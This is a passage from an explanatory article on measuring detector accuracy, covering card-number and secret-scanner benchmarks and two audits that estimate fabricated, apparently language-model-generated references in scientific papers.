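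The test material, which came from ai4privacy, may also have favoured the looser patterns. Elmahallawy and colleagues don't report how many of its card numbers pass Luhn. If many fail, patterns without a checksum gain recall by matching numbers that no bank could have issued. The detection results also omit precision, so readers can't tell how many timestamps or order numbers the patterns wrongly flag. The looser patterns are still a reasonable choice for this program, because a false alarm does little harm when the software puts the original number back, while a missed card number goes to an outside company.

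The program's output would make poor test data for anyone else. It encrypts the digits of a card number without recalculating the check digit, and only 8.5% of its substitute card numbers were valid, about what chance would produce. A Luhn check run on such text would appear to miss more than 90% of the cards.

It is worth running the checksum on the items labelled as real before using any test set. If many fail, the team should report recall separately for valid and invalid numbers, so that readers can tell whether low recall comes from the detector or the data.

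### How SecretSifter's benchmark was built

Real data avoids these problems but has others. Gorijala tested *SecretSifter*, the web traffic scanner mentioned earlier, on 198 values from 56 working applications at one organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidate values without seeing any scanner's results. GPT-5.5 confirmed 89.9% of them with high confidence, and an analyst then added values that the models had missed.

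The scanner found 158 of the 198 values (79.8%) and raised 24 false alarms, for a precision of 86.8%. TruffleHog had slightly higher precision, 89.9%, but found only 71 values. Several features of the benchmark affect how these results should be interpreted.

Forty of the 198 values are application IDs and resource addresses, which are not secrets on their own. Gorijala kept them because an attacker may need them to use a secret found nearby. He did not recalculate the results without them, but the totals imply that the scanner found between 75% and 100% of the actual secrets. It missed 40 values. If those were all identifiers, it found every secret. If it found all 40 identifiers, it caught 118 of 158 secrets, and its precision would be 65% if flagged identifiers counted as false alarms.

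Another 37 values are encrypted settings whose key is in the same application. *SecretSifter* has a decoder for these and found them all, while the other scanners found none. Without these values, its lead over TruffleHog narrows to 75% against 44%. Gorijala also gave four of the other scanners six extra rules suited to this organisation's secrets. The best of those four scanners then did about as well as *SecretSifter* on the unencrypted values, with no statistically significant difference.

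That result suggests the original lead came largely from familiarity. Gorijala acknowledges that some of the scanner's rules were written with knowledge of the credential types in this environment, and that the scores should not be used to predict results at other companies. Beskorovainyi reports such an advantage for GLiNER Guard, a personal-data detector that found 87.1% of identifiers in its own developers' dataset and 70.8% in another. Beskorovainyi therefore ignores a tool's results on its own developers' dataset when deciding whether it passes.

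The labels are also a weak point, because a secret that both the model and the analyst overlooked is missing from the benchmark. No scanner loses points for missing it, and a scanner that finds it may even have the finding counted as a false alarm. The paper also credits Claude with all 161 unencrypted values "by construction", which suggests that the analyst added few or none of those. If so, the benchmark measures how well scanners find what one language model found. Labelling every scanner's findings as well, along with a random sample of text that no scanner flagged, would reduce this problem.

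A test set also stops giving independent results once developers have studied the program's errors on it and made changes. Beskorovainyi used up six sets this way and, before running the seventh, published the documents, the decision rules and a promise to report the outcome whatever it was. Most teams don't need to go that far, but they can at least keep one set of labelled candidates that nobody looks at until the rules are final.

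### Estimating a rate when lookups make mistakes

Sometimes the aim is to find out how common a problem is, and not to judge individual items. A detector with known error rates can then be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. The calculation is:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a checker flags 4% of the references in a set of new manuscripts and 3% of those in papers from 2019, before chatbots could have fabricated any. If it catches 80% of fabrications, the estimated share of fabricated references in the new manuscripts is (4 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 1.3%. This estimate is very sensitive to the baseline. If the checker now wrongly flags 3.5% of genuine references, perhaps because authors cite more web pages, the estimate falls to about 0.7%.

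*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). A search for each cited title in a combined index found 95.1% of them, leaving 4.9% unmatched. Using a language model to remove entries that were not academic references cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further.

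The remaining references were still a mixture of fabrications, obscure works and extraction errors. Their share of all references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. İlter's corrected rate for survey papers, 0.14%, is of the same order.

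Their estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is less exact than it looks. The data end in August, and the team assumed that the trend continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team read a 10% sample and, judging by the numbers, scaled up the result.

### Counting confirmed fabrications instead

A second audit tried to identify individual fabrications. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million carried a PubMed ID, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each article. A program compared each of these citations with the PubMed record for its ID. Fixed rules and a language model removed mismatches that looked like formatting errors, and the program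 searched four databases for the rest. It found no trace of 4,046 cited works, spread over 2,810 papers.

Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts, which gave a precision of 91%. At that precision, about 3,700 of the 4,046 references were fabricated. The sample did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the filters removed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

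| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of a problem | The title matches nothing | The PubMed ID belongs to a different work |
| How they handle errors | Subtract the level before chatbots | Filter, then check a sample by hand |
| What they can miss | Real titles with invented authors; fabrications that several papers already cite | References without a PubMed ID; fabrications that the filters took for formatting errors |
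| What they can overcount | Genuine works, if databases now miss more of them than before | Genuine works that all four databases lack |
| Can they name the fabricated references? | No | Yes, with some errors |

The two audits covered similar literature, but their rates differ by a factor of about 27. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% of references implies about 1,390 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year.

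The excluded references could explain the gap. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed ID, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But a reader commenting at Retraction Watch argues that the most blatant fakes are among these. Few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them by matching titles automatically. An invented paper would usually match nothing and get no ID. If that is right, the audit caught mainly the fabrications that a matching program had linked to the wrong article. A fabrication rate of only about 1.2% among the excluded references would account for the whole gap.

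The higher estimate could also be too high. If authors now cite more very new papers or obscure sources that the databases lack, the unmatched share rises even without fabrication. A rise of 0.1 percentage points from this cause would account for more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. But the estimate could also miss fabricated references, because Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if several papers cite it, and they report that non-existent works increasingly meet that condition. The true number is probably well above the *Lancet* count, but neither audit establishes it.

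They agree much better about the trend, with both finding the steepest growth from mid-2024. Both also found that most affected papers contain only a few bad references. A constant error rate can't explain the rise in the *Lancet* audit. The audit found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023. Even if all of those were false alarms, the same error rate would account for only 8% of the figure for late 2025.

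### What the audits say about cause

Neither audit shows who or what produced a particular reference. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields where more abstracts show signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields), and they found the same pattern among individual papers. But authors who use a model to polish their English may differ from others in many ways. Authors with unmatched references, for example, had published much less before 2023, so inexperience could account for part of the pattern.

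Topaz and colleagues name paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one pair of authors published 11 papers in a single surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene editing and nanovaccines. The letter describes this as consistent with a paper mill, though a paper mill may also use a language model. Changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed to the rise.

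The timing still makes language models the most likely main cause. CIDRAP notes that papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so work written with the first widely used chatbots would have appeared in large numbers from about mid-2024. That argument applies to the total, and Zhao and colleagues say their "hallucinated citations" are an estimated excess, not a judgment about individual references. An editor therefore can't use their rate as evidence against an author.
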